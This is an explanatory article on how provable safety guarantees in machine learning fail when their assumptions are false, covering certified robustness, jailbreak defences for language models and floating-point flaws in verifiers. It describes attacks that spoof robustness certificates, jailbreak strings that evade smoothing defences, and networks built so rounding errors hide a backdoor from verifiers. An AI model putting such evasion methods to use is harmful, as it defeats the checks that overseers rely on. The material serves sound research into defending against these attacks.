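# How provable safety guarantees in machine learning fail when their assumptions break

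## What a provable guarantee claims and on what conditions

A provable safety guarantee is a mathematical statement that a system will behave acceptably if certain conditions hold. Machine learning has many such guarantees, including ones about image recognition under attack, the error rates of commercial or medical predictions, and the movements of robots. Some researchers hope to extend the approach to advanced AI in general, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Proofs are attractive because they cover every case that meets their conditions, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try.

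But these conditions can be false. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) applied conformal prediction to eight supply-chain tasks during COVID-19. This method outputs a set of possible answers meant to contain the true one 90% of the time. On the task of predicting payment terms, the share of sets that contained the true answer fell by 77.1 percentage points after July 2020. The theorem behind the method was correct, but it assumes that new data resemble old data in a way they no longer did during the pandemic.

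### The conditional form

Provable safety guarantees all have the form "if assumptions A hold, then the system has property S." Many are probabilistic, meaning that under those assumptions S holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ (delta) is the small chance of failure that the proof allows. An assumption is a condition that the proof uses but does not establish.

A and S often refer to classifiers and probability distributions. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit" for a photograph. A probability distribution gives each possible outcome its likelihood. Treating data as draws from a distribution means assuming that some source produces each kind of example with a certain frequency. The δ in a guarantee is often a probability under one particular distribution. If the system meets a different distribution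 in use, δ is still correct for the original distribution, but that distribution no longer describes the user's situation.

A guarantee can fail its user in three ways. The proof may contain a mistake, so that S does not follow from A. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) recounts how Kempe's 1879 argument that four colours suffice for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. The proof may also be right but A false, as happened with the supply-chain predictions. Finally, the proof may be right and A true, but S not what the user needed. In an example from *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a programmer who wants to factor a number C asks for two numbers whose product is C. The program provably delivers them, but given 14 it returns 1 and 14, and it always returns 1 and C, because the programmer forgot to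 rule that out.

These failures call for different remedies. Another mathematician or a proof-checking program can find a mistake in a proof. Rechecking the proof cannot reveal a false assumption, because the proof is valid whether or not A is true of the world, so someone has to check A against the world. If S is wrong, the people who will live with the system should be consulted.

A false assumption does not show that harm will follow, either. If a theorem proves "if A then S" and A is false, S may be true or false. Lee's eight tasks went through the same upheaval, and the guarantee lapsed for all of them, but on one task, predicting the sales office, coverage dropped by only 0.1 of a percentage point. The theorem does not explain why coverage barely changed there.

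### What a doubtful assumption costs

How much should a user worry about an assumption that is probably true? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the arithmetic. They were writing about catastrophes to which scientists assign tiny probabilities, with the Large Hadron Collider as their test case, but the formula is general:

P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

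A certified risk is only the factor P(harm | A), the chance of harm given that the argument holds. The user wants to know the chance of harm whether or not the argument holds.

Suppose a proof certifies a risk of one in a million. Suppose the user is 99% sure that the assumptions hold, and thinks that if they do not, harm has a one in ten chance. Then

P(harm) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00000099 + 0.001,

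or about one in a thousand. That is a thousand times the certified figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. A better theorem would hardly help. If the mathematicians brought the certified risk down to one in a billion, the total would still be one in a thousand. To shrink the contribution of the doubt to one in a million, the user would need to be 99.999% sure of the assumptions.

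The one in ten is the least certain number in the sum. The guarantee doesn't cover what happens when A is false, so that figure could be anywhere from zero to one. The total risk could therefore be anywhere from just under one in a million to just over one in a hundred. With 99% confidence in A, the proof alone determines the risk only to within a factor of ten thousand. A tighter estimate requires knowledge of how the system behaves outside its assumptions.

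The same reasoning applies to a proof that allows no chance of failure. It sets P(harm | A) to zero, but as Ord and colleagues point out, P(harm) can still be greater than zero.

"Probing the Improbable" gives an example in which a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. The paper's evidence for the rate of flaws comes from biomedical research. A statistical model fitted to a large database suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all applied the scrutiny of the top tier. This is at best a rough guide to the reliability of a theorem.

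More useful here is the way they split the soundness of an argument into three parts: T, the background theory is adequate; M, the model built from it is adequate; and C, the calculations are correct. Taking the correctness of the calculations to be independent of the rest, they write

P(T, M, C) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

A machine-checked proof raises P(C) close to one but does not raise the other two factors. Most of the assumptions behind machine-learning guarantees belong to M.

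Ord and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that doubt about an argument could as easily mean the true risk is lower than stated as higher. That is fair for a stated risk of 40%, but when the stated risk is one in a million, practically any other value is higher, so doubt raises the estimate. The second objection is that the exercise is hopeless because every argument might be flawed. They reply that a separate argument, resting on different grounds, reduces the chance that all the arguments fail. The grounds must differ because two proofs that rely on the same false assumption both fail.

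### The dispute over program proofs

Long before they had this argument about machine learning, computer scientists debated whether anyone could prove an ordinary program correct. According to McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved a small program correct in the late 1940s, using a method that Robert Floyd generalized in 1967.

Such a proof needs a specification, a formal statement of the property to be proved. A specification describes a result but not how to reach it. In Smith's example, the specification for a milk round might require one delivery to each store over the shortest total distance, while the program has to list the turns to take. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that another system meets its specification.

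The computer scientist Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, looked forward to proofs covering the program, its compiler (the software that translates it into machine instructions) and the hardware. University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012) reproduces a passage in which he expected confidence in the results to be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics."

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought program verification was misguided. They argued that a written proof is not enough to make mathematicians believe a theorem. Confidence grows as colleagues read the proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere, and the result survives. They describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who reached contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and could not find the error in either. They argued that nobody will ever give a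 program verification this scrutiny, because it runs to dozens of pages for even a small program and contains no idea worth passing on, so people cannot come to believe verifications the way they believe theorems. They also argued that proofs of small algorithms would not combine into a proof of a large system, because changing one line of a real program can break it in ways nobody can predict.

Communications of the ACM printed the replies in November 1979 as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. W. D. Maurer of George Washington University answered the point about readers by noting that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, yet people trust the compiler. On size, Maurer replied that the proof of a main program can rely on subroutines already proved correct, so a careful change to the program affects only part of the proof.

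The compiler analogy is a good answer, but it shifts the trust to the verifier. Harvey Abramson of the University of British Columbia asked in the same pages whether anyone would believe a verifier that was run on itself and returned "Verified", and why. A verifier is sound if whatever it declares proved is true of the thing it models. A sound verifier may still fail to prove a correct program, which is inconvenient, but an unsound one may pass a program that is wrong. Even a sound verifier with an inaccurate model can prove things that are true of the model but false of the real system.

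De Millo and colleagues had also objected that a programmer whose program comes back "VERIFIED" still "does not know within what limits it will work". Maurer called this a misunderstanding. A correctness proof has an entry assertion, which lists what must be true when the program starts, and an exit assertion, which describes what will be true when it ends. These are the 1979 terms for the A and the S in "if A then S". The limits are all in the entry assertion, and a program can often test whether its own input falls within them. Maurer did concede a related point, that people turn what they want into a formal specification informally, and no proof can cover that step: "we have no way of proving what users want."

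The 1979 argument's premise about readers has held up worst. De Millo and colleagues predicted that verifiers would never output "VERIFIED" for real programs, yet by 1989 verification researchers could cite work on compilers, operating systems and hardware. Their remark about the informal step has held up much better. Leslie Lamport, who had written one of the hostile letters, later said in a comment on that *Letter to the Editor* that the paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions from them.

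Smith argued that a proof of correctness does not show that a program's model fits the world. His example was the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland, which reported a large Soviet missile attack on October 5, 1960, because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. Nobody had proved the system correct, but Smith thought a proof would probably not have helped. Programs act on a model of their surroundings, and every model has to leave things out to be usable. The specification is written in the terms of the same model, so a proof only relates two formal descriptions, the program and the specification. Smith wanted to call the result "relative consistency" instead of correctness. The designers' model left out the moon, so a specification written in its terms would have left it out too. Simulation has the same limitation, because it runs inside a model. Smith still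 thought proofs worth attempting, since the attempt forces people to spell out the model and often reveals bugs.

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that algorithms are logical structures, which are open to deductive proof, while programs are causal models of those structures, which cannot be proved this way. He concluded that a completely reliable general method for guaranteeing how programs perform was "not even a theoretical possibility". The researchers William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young summarized his case in three claims, which Barwise (1989) sets out with the replies in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. The first is that verification aims to guarantee a program's performance by mathematics. The second is that mathematics can do this for algorithms, which machines cannot execute, but not for programs, which they can.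 The third is that there is therefore little to gain from trying, and much to lose through wasted effort and false confidence.

Verification researchers first attacked the premise about aims. In a letter published in March 1989 as *Editorial Process Verification*, ten of them called it a straw man. They said that the technical literature carefully stated the limits of proofs and that nobody was promising an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare had promised one. Hoare had written that the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment" follow from its text by pure deduction. Barwise's article left out those four words, which stated the assumption behind Hoare's claim. The mathematician Richard Dudley noticed the omission and complained that Fetzer, too, had criticised the passage without mentioning the misquotation.

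Bevier and colleagues argued that anyone who claims mathematics cannot be applied to a running program must also reject its use in all of physical science. A physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but they considered the gap small enough for the model to be useful. They wrote that they wanted highly accurate predictions, not mathematical certainty. *Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019), a post to a mailing list on system safety, offers a much shorter refutation: any program can be proved in one step to meet a specification that is logically equivalent to "true". This refutes the bare claim that nobody can verify a real program, but it also shows that a guarantee can be empty if S places no requirements on the program.

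The remaining premise concerns futility. The computer scientists John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the magazine's editor had invited to put the quarrel in perspective, criticized proponents for overstating what verification could do and Fetzer for treating evidence that a program will run correctly as an explanation of why it must. A proof shows that certain kinds of error are absent, which is worth knowing. Fetzer's position in the letters was milder than the article's title suggests. He argued that since verification cannot guarantee a program's performance, nobody should pursue it in the belief that it can, and hardly anyone on the other side disagreed.

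The logician Barwise described the remaining problem as ordinary in applied mathematics. Theorems about the world hold if the axioms are true or the model fits, and there is usually no way to prove that either condition is met. Models fit computers well, because people built the machines and understand them, but they fit the surroundings and the users far less well. Barwise expected the serious mismatches there, in air traffic control and missile defence. The problem is harder still for a learned classifier, because its inputs come directly from those surroundings. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, notes that someone verifying a security design will typically assume that the encryption is unbreakable, and argues that every such assumption "needs to be addressed somehow", though not necessarily by formal proof.

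In machine learning, the assumptions that most need addressing are these:

- The attacker makes only the kinds of change that the proof considered.
- The computer does exact arithmetic, without rounding.
- The data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order.
- The engineer knows how abruptly the relevant quantities can change, and how the controlled system moves.
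- The program that runs is a faithful version of the algorithm that somebody analysed.
- The specification captures what people need from the system.

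## Certified robustness and the assumed range of attacks

The first assumption on that list, that the attacker makes only the kinds of change the proof considered, matters most for adversarial examples. These are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier answer wrongly. Many proposed defences did well in tests, but stronger attacks later broke most of them. Certified defences are meant to end that cycle by proving, for a given input, that no change within a stated range can alter the classifier's answer.

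The threat model is the set of changes that the proof allows the attacker to make. For images, it is nearly always a norm ball. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, and a norm measures the size of a change to that list. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, and the ℓ0 norm is the count of numbers that changed. A norm ball of radius r around an image contains every image within distance r of it. The certified radius is the largest r for which the method can prove that the answer stays the same throughout the ball.

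### Randomized smoothing

The most widely used method for large networks is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest guarantee that it can give under the ℓ2 norm. The method starts from any classifier, called the base classifier, and builds a new one from it:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every value in each copy. The standard deviation of the noise is σ.
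2. Run the base classifier on each noisy copy.
3. Return the label that comes up most often.

Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives this winning label to a noisy copy. If p is more than one half, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

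Suppose an attacker shifts the image by δ. The cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same amount. Among all base classifiers that give the winning label to at least a share p of the original cloud, the one that gives it to the smallest share of the shifted cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. This worst-case classifier gives the winning label to a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the shifted cloud, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. That share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). The real base classifier gives the winning label to at least as large a share, so the label keeps its majority within that distance.

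This argument assumes nothing about the network, so the method works on networks too large for other proofs. The threat model is defined by ‖δ‖, the length of the change. The proof covers every change shorter than R, whatever its pattern, but does not cover changes of length R or more.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is not above one half, the program abstains. An unlucky sample can still produce too large a radius, with a probability of up to 0.1%. Sampling also limits the radius to 3.8σ, because the bound on p is only about 0.99993 even if all 100,000 copies agree. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and truly Gaussian noise, which computers only approximate.

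### How much the ball leaves out

Suppose each colour value runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the lower bound on p is 0.99. Then the certified radius R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Brightening each value by 0.02 is barely visible, but the change has length 0.02 × √150,528, or about 7.8. That is nearly seven times the certified radius, and four times the largest radius any image could get at this noise level. Standard image files store each value in steps of 1/255, and brightening the whole image by even one step is a change of length 1.52, which is still larger than R.

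The ball also includes some much more conspicuous changes, if they are concentrated in relatively few pixels. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by all 255 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

The smoothed classifier may well give the same answer for a slightly brighter photograph, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Cohen and colleagues also showed that no proof from the same information can certify a radius larger than R, because for any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same label probabilities would produce a smoothed classifier whose answer changes. Proving a larger radius requires a different kind of noise or more information about the network.

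The choice of norm matters for the same reason. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analyse the case where the certificate uses one norm and the attacker another. For an input with d values, an ℓ2 certificate of radius R protects against an attacker who may change every value only if each change is at most R/√d. For the photograph above, that limit is 0.003. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports this problem in language models that flag malicious network traffic. Its certificates use the ℓ2 norm, but its threat model limits the change to each feature separately. On one dataset, a Llama 3 model was correct and certified on 76.2% of samples at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05, but on 69.4% at 0.187, the radius needed to cover the threat model. For a Qwen3 model, the figure fell from 67.5% to 55.0%.

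Even inside the ball, certificates cover only some images. Researchers usually measure this coverage by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with at least a given certified radius. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0. They reached 12% at radius 3.0, which covers brightening every pixel by one step but not by two.

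Certified accuracy has improved since, though slowly at the larger radii. One obstacle is that large radii require high noise, while low noise gives good accuracy at small radii. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let the noise level vary from image to image. A second smoothed classifier picks the level, and its choice is certified to stay constant for nearby images, because the proof fails if an attacker can change it. Their relative improvements over earlier methods on ImageNet were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy at radius 1.5, with 72.3% accuracy on unaltered images. Methods that first clean the noisy copies with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, remain very strong. *Certified Robustness from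 Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) beats the other leading methods in its ImageNet comparison but not these, though it runs 9 to 12 times faster.

Another family of methods avoids sampling by building networks whose output provably cannot change by more than K times the change in the input. Dividing the network's decision margin by K then gives a certified radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy at radius 1 to 22.4%, from 14.2% for an earlier network of this type, and reached 41.2% at the smaller radius of 36/255, or 0.14. For the more common ReLU networks, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.37 percentage points over the best previous results on two smaller image benchmarks.

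### Spoofed certificates

An attacker who knows how a certificate works can try to make a classifier certify a wrong answer. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) presents such an attack on image classifiers. Ordinary attacks look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, but this one allows large changes and penalises features that make them look unnatural, such as rough texture and shifts in colour. The result resembles a soft change of lighting. A smoothed classifier computes its certified radius from how consistently it labels noisy copies of an image, so the attack also alters the image to make the classifier give those copies the same wrong label.

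Ghiasi and colleagues tested the attack only on images for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. The less restricted version always succeeded, and a version limited to greyscale changes succeeded 98.5% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the false certificates were on average stronger than the true ones at all four noise levels. At σ = 0.5, for example, the mean certified radius was 0.65 for altered images and 0.47 for natural ones. The results were weaker on ImageNet, where the mean radii were almost equal at σ = 0.25, but altered images averaged 0.38 against 0.61 for natural ones at σ = 0.5, and 0.64 against 1.04 at σ = 1.0. To save computing time, the researchers tried only ten wrong labels per ImageNet image, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

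They also attacked CROWN-IBP, a method that certifies ℓ∞ balls by tracking the range of possible values through each layer of a network. With an allowed change of 8/255 per value, the larger CIFAR-10 models gave a correct label and a certificate to about 29% of natural images. They gave a wrong label and a certificate to about 33% of the altered ones. With an allowed change of 2/255 the figures were about 46% and 50%. (The paper's prose puts the success rate at 2/255 at roughly 15%, which does not match its own table.)

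None of this contradicts a theorem. A certificate of radius 0.65 on an altered image means that the classifier gives every image within 0.65 of it the same label. The classifier did so, but the label was wrong for all of them. The original photograph was more than 0.65 away from the altered image, so the certificate did not apply to it.

The threat model is needed to connect the certificate to a correct answer. Suppose the user knows that the attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, and the image that arrives has a certified radius of 0.65. Then the unaltered original must lie within that radius and have the same label, so if the classifier gets the original right, it gets the altered version right too. Without the limit on the attacker, the original may lie outside that radius, and the proof still guarantees that nearby images share a label but not that the label is right.

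Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that ignores its input and returns one fixed label with probability 0.75. It would earn a certificate everywhere, and the certificates would be worthless. They conclude that one cannot tell from the existence of a certificate whether someone has tampered with the input. In a security setting, a certificate may help the attacker, who can skip the region where it rules out a successful attack. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses certified radii to guide its search. The attack found the smallest successful changes 74% more often than comparable attacks, and cut the median size of the changes by more than 10%.

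### Certificates for language models

The usual reason for assuming a small norm ball is that the attacker wants to go unnoticed, but someone attacking a chatbot does not need to. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce harmful content that its developers trained it to refuse. One automated kind adds a string of characters, often gibberish, to a harmful request. Certificates for language models therefore assume a limit on how much text the attacker adds or changes, not on how visible the change is.

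*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure called erase-and-check. It relies on a safety filter, a separate program that labels text as harmful or safe. In the simplest version, the procedure removes up to d tokens (words or pieces of words) from the end of the prompt, one at a time, and runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, it rejects the prompt.

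If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the filter catches that version, the procedure rejects the prompt, whatever the added tokens were. The filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests is therefore a provable lower bound on the procedure's detection rate under such attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, this rate was 92% on 520 requests from a standard benchmark. With a small classifier trained for the job, it was 100% on 120 of those requests. With d set to 20, the procedure correctly passed 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using the classifier.

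Certification takes more computation when the threat model is wider. If the attacker may insert a block of tokens anywhere, the number of versions to check grows with the prompt length times d. If the added tokens may be scattered, it grows roughly as the prompt length to the power d. For scattered tokens, the small classifier took 0.32 seconds per prompt when d was 2 and 28 seconds when d was 6.

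The guarantee depends on the filter catching the plain request. If an attacker rewords the request without adding anything to it, the result is a new plain request, and the guarantee then depends on the filter catching that wording, which the benchmark may not represent.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomized smoothing to prompts. They had noticed that gibberish attack strings are fragile, so that changing a few characters usually stops them from working. SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, and runs the language model on all of them. It then takes a majority vote on whether the responses are jailbroken and returns a response that agrees with the majority. If α is the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, the probability that the defence succeeds is the binomial sum

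Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if and only if at least k of the string's characters change. Under this assumption, α is the probability that the random changes hit the string in at least k places, which can be calculated by counting. The formal proof in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) first derives the binomial sum, then uses k-instability to find α. Without k-instability, the sum still holds, but the value of α is unknown.

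SmoothLLM's guarantee is weaker than the one smoothing gives for images. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for every base classifier and every change shorter than R. SmoothLLM's certificate covers only attack strings with a particular weakness, and the attacker chooses the string. Robey and colleagues called this assumption a simplification, and their tests gave it some support. SmoothLLM cut the success rate of one gibberish attack to below 1% on two models, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. But against an attack that rewords the request persuasively, it only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

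Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how well k-instability holds. They took 500 harmful prompts, generated attacks of both kinds against Llama 2 and Vicuna, and counted how often the attacks still worked after various numbers of random character changes. Under k-instability, the success rate should drop to zero at some k. Instead it decayed gradually towards a floor above zero. For one gibberish attack on Llama 2, the fitted curve for k scattered changes was

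success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

so about 1.3% of attempts would get through however many characters changed. When the changes formed a single block, the floor was about 4.3%. The rewording attack generally decayed more slowly and had a higher floor, since a few wrong letters do not hide the meaning of a sentence.

They replace the condition with a probabilistic one. A string is (k, ε)-unstable if, after at least k of its characters change, the attack still works with probability at most ε. The new lower bound on α is the old value times (1 − ε). The original assumption was too optimistic, not "overly conservative" as they describe it. It sets ε to zero, and the defense's certified chance of success falls as ε rises, so the old certificate overstated that chance.

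The new version also has a gap, because its condition applies to each attack string separately, while the fitted curve averages over many strings. Suppose the average success rate after k changes is 5%. If every string has a 5% chance of succeeding on each altered copy, it will succeed on a majority of ten copies only about three times in a million. But if one string in twenty still works after every alteration and the rest never do, the average is also 5%, and the vote fails for one string in twenty.

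Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge other limits. They tested only models with seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and the fitted numbers may not carry over to other attacks or models. They also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence during use. The certificate therefore holds only if future attack strings are about as fragile as those in the sample.

Later work again assumes that the attacker changes only a limited amount of text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the structural part of the prompt fixed, randomly removes parts of the rest, and certifies the result against a bounded number of changed tokens. On Llama 3, this reduced the success rate of one class of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. The method does not need k-instability, but a fully reworded request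 can exceed any small bound on changed tokens.

### Whether a list of permitted changes can be complete

Defenders of certification reply that a valid certificate rules out one class of attack for good, because no new attack can find a wrong answer inside a ball where the proof has established the right one. Cullen and colleagues accept that this improves security, but they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections, resulting in "security theater". This concern is plausible, but they offer no measurements of how users respond.

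Defenders can also point out that norm balls are only a starting point. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have extended smoothing to other norms and to geometric transformations such as rotation. Certified defences also exist against patches, where the attacker controls one region of the image, and against swapping words for listed synonyms. If researchers can certify models against each new kind of change they discover, the certificates may eventually cover every change that matters.

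Separate certificates for two kinds of change do not cover both changes made together. If one proof covers rotated versions of a photograph and another covers brightened versions, neither covers a version that is both rotated and brightened. Covering such combinations takes a new proof for a much larger set of images.

It is harder still to decide what the list should contain. Ideally, it would include every change that leaves the correct answer the same. For a stop sign, that includes dusk, snow, dirt and a few stickers. Human judgement is the only standard for what belongs, and norms are a poor substitute. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) shows changes to a single photograph that are equally large in the ℓ∞ norm, although some preserve the correct label and others do not. A ball big enough to hold all the harmless changes also holds some that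 should change the answer, and a smaller ball leaves out harmless ones. Researchers have tried using neural networks to measure how similar two images look to a person, but attackers can fool those networks too, so a certificate based on such a measure would need another certificate for the measure itself.

A threat model that includes every possible change is certainly complete, but only a classifier that gives every input the same answer can be robust to all of them, like the useless one in Cullen and colleagues' example. Any useful threat model therefore has to leave out some changes, and a proof about the classifier cannot show that attackers will avoid them. Testing can reveal an omission if an attack from outside the threat model succeeds, but failed attacks never show that the model covers enough.

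An assumed range of attacks is easiest to justify when the system's design restricts the attacker. Suppose a machine takes a majority vote among five sensors, and an attacker can physically reach only one. It is then reasonable to assume that at most one sensor is wrong, and engineers can support that assumption by inspecting the wiring and the locks. A camera on a public road and a chatbot open to anyone have no comparable restriction.

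## Exact arithmetic and networks that run on real hardware

A robustness certificate can fail because of rounding, even if the attacker stays within the assumed range. Most certificates are theorems about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network computes with rounded ones. The difference is usually tiny, but a certificate covers every input in a region, including inputs where two labels are almost tied and a tiny difference decides the answer. Someone can also design a network so that rounding makes the difference large.

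### Why a sum depends on precision and order

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision uses 64 bits and keeps 53 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion, but just above that only the even ones. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this to show that a sum can depend on the order of its terms:

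(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

In the first order the 1 disappears, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. The result also depends on precision, since single precision, which uses 32 bits, has the same rounding problem at 2²⁴, about 17 million. There, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, while in double precision it is 1. In the 16-bit format the problem starts at 2,048.

A neural network mostly computes long sums. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and then usually applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. The network's mathematical definition does not specify the order of addition, because order does not affect a sum of real numbers. A graphics processor splits each sum among many parallel units. The order can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of images in a batch,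 and it may vary from one run to the next.

### Where verifiers assume real numbers

A complete verifier can prove every true robustness property, given enough time. One common kind describes the network as a set of equations, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU neuron that records whether it passes its sum on or outputs zero. A solver then searches for an input inside the norm ball that gets a different label. If it proves that none exists, the property holds. The equations assume exact real arithmetic, because they set each neuron's value equal to its exact weighted sum. The solver, however, runs in floating point and may wrongly conclude that no solution exists.

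Bound propagation, the approach behind CROWN-IBP, is faster. It starts from the range of values each pixel can take and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the right label is above the highest possible score of every other label, the network is robust on that ball. The ranges tend to be too wide, so the method often fails to prove true properties. More refined versions carry formulas instead of ranges, or split the problem into smaller pieces until the ranges are tight enough.

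Careful implementations of bound propagation use outward rounding, which rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up. The range therefore still contains the exact value despite the verifier's own rounding errors, but it may not contain the deployed network's output, which is also rounded.

### The first false certificates

In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched for images almost exactly the certified distance from the point where the label changes. At that distance, a rounding error can change the answer. According to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), they were the first to show that rounding in the network leads complete verifiers to issue false certificates. Their attack works only if the verifier and the network use different precisions.

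Also in 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the solver's arithmetic. They built networks with a backdoor, a hidden component that changes the answers when a trigger appears in the input, and chose the weights so that these errors concealed it. Verifiers that rely only on bound propagation do not have this weakness.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022, published 2024) attacked the calculation of the certified radius. Rounding can make the computed radius slightly larger than the true one, and they looked for adversarial examples between the two. In the weaker of their two threat models, they succeeded over 50% of the time against random linear classifiers and up to 15% of the time against a neural network. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) could not reproduce Jin et al.'s attack on randomized smoothing, but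 they found another flaw in randomized smoothing.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish two properties that had both been called "soundness". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the exact, real-number network. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce, given the network's precision, its rounding rule and every order in which its hardware might add numbers. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic guarantees only theoretical soundness.

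Their proofs use a very simple network that only adds fixed numbers. Suppose a verifier adds them in some order with outward rounding. By their Proposition 6.1, the resulting range contains the exact sum whatever the order. If that order also gives the smallest result possible on the deployed machine, the verifier's lower bound is safe for that machine. Likewise, its upper bound is safe if the order gives the largest possible result. So if the hardware always adds in one known order, a verifier that copies this order is practically sound.

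Proposition 6.2 covers hardware that may add numbers in any order. For every fixed rounding rule in the floating-point standard, some numbers and some order of addition give a result outside the verifier's range. For example, suppose the verifier computes (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ under the usual rule. Every step is exact, so even with outward rounding its range is the single number 2⁵³ + 2. A machine that starts from 2⁵³ and adds the ones separately rounds back to 2⁵³ each time, so it returns 2⁵³.

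A verifier could try to find the worst order in which to add the numbers, but going from largest to smallest, for example, does not always give the smallest sum. Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard, which would mean that a fast method is unlikely to exist.

They then built networks to exploit the gap. They took a network that reads handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset and added a detector neuron whose inputs are always 1. Its output is therefore the sum of its weights, which they chose so that the computed sum depends on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of the additions. For some values of the sum, the network works normally, with 98.11% accuracy. For others, the scores shift by one place among the ten digits and accuracy falls to 0.11%. The sum depends on the machine, so the same network works well on one computer and misreads almost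 every image on another.

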